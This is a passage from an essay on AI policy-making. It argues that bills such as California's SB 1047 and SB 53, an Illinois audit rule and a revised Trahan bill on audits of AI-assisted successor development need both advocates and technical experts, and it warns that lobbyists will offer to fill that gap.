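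The record suggests that advocates and experts both needed to contribute to the content of laws. Advocates produced SB 1047, which failed. Newsom's experts then wrote a report with recommendations, but they had no votes and needed Wiener and his sponsors to turn it into SB 53. The Illinois audit rule needed both someone to argue for it and someone who could write a workable definition of an auditor. Didech kept the rule after legislators examined whether enough competent firms existed, which is the kind of question a think tank or a well-trained aide can answer.

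The new Congress will need that sort of help quickly. Trahan's revised bill would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and few people in Washington know how to check this. An office that wants to write the rule will have to find someone who does, and AI companies' lobbyists will be among the first to offer help.
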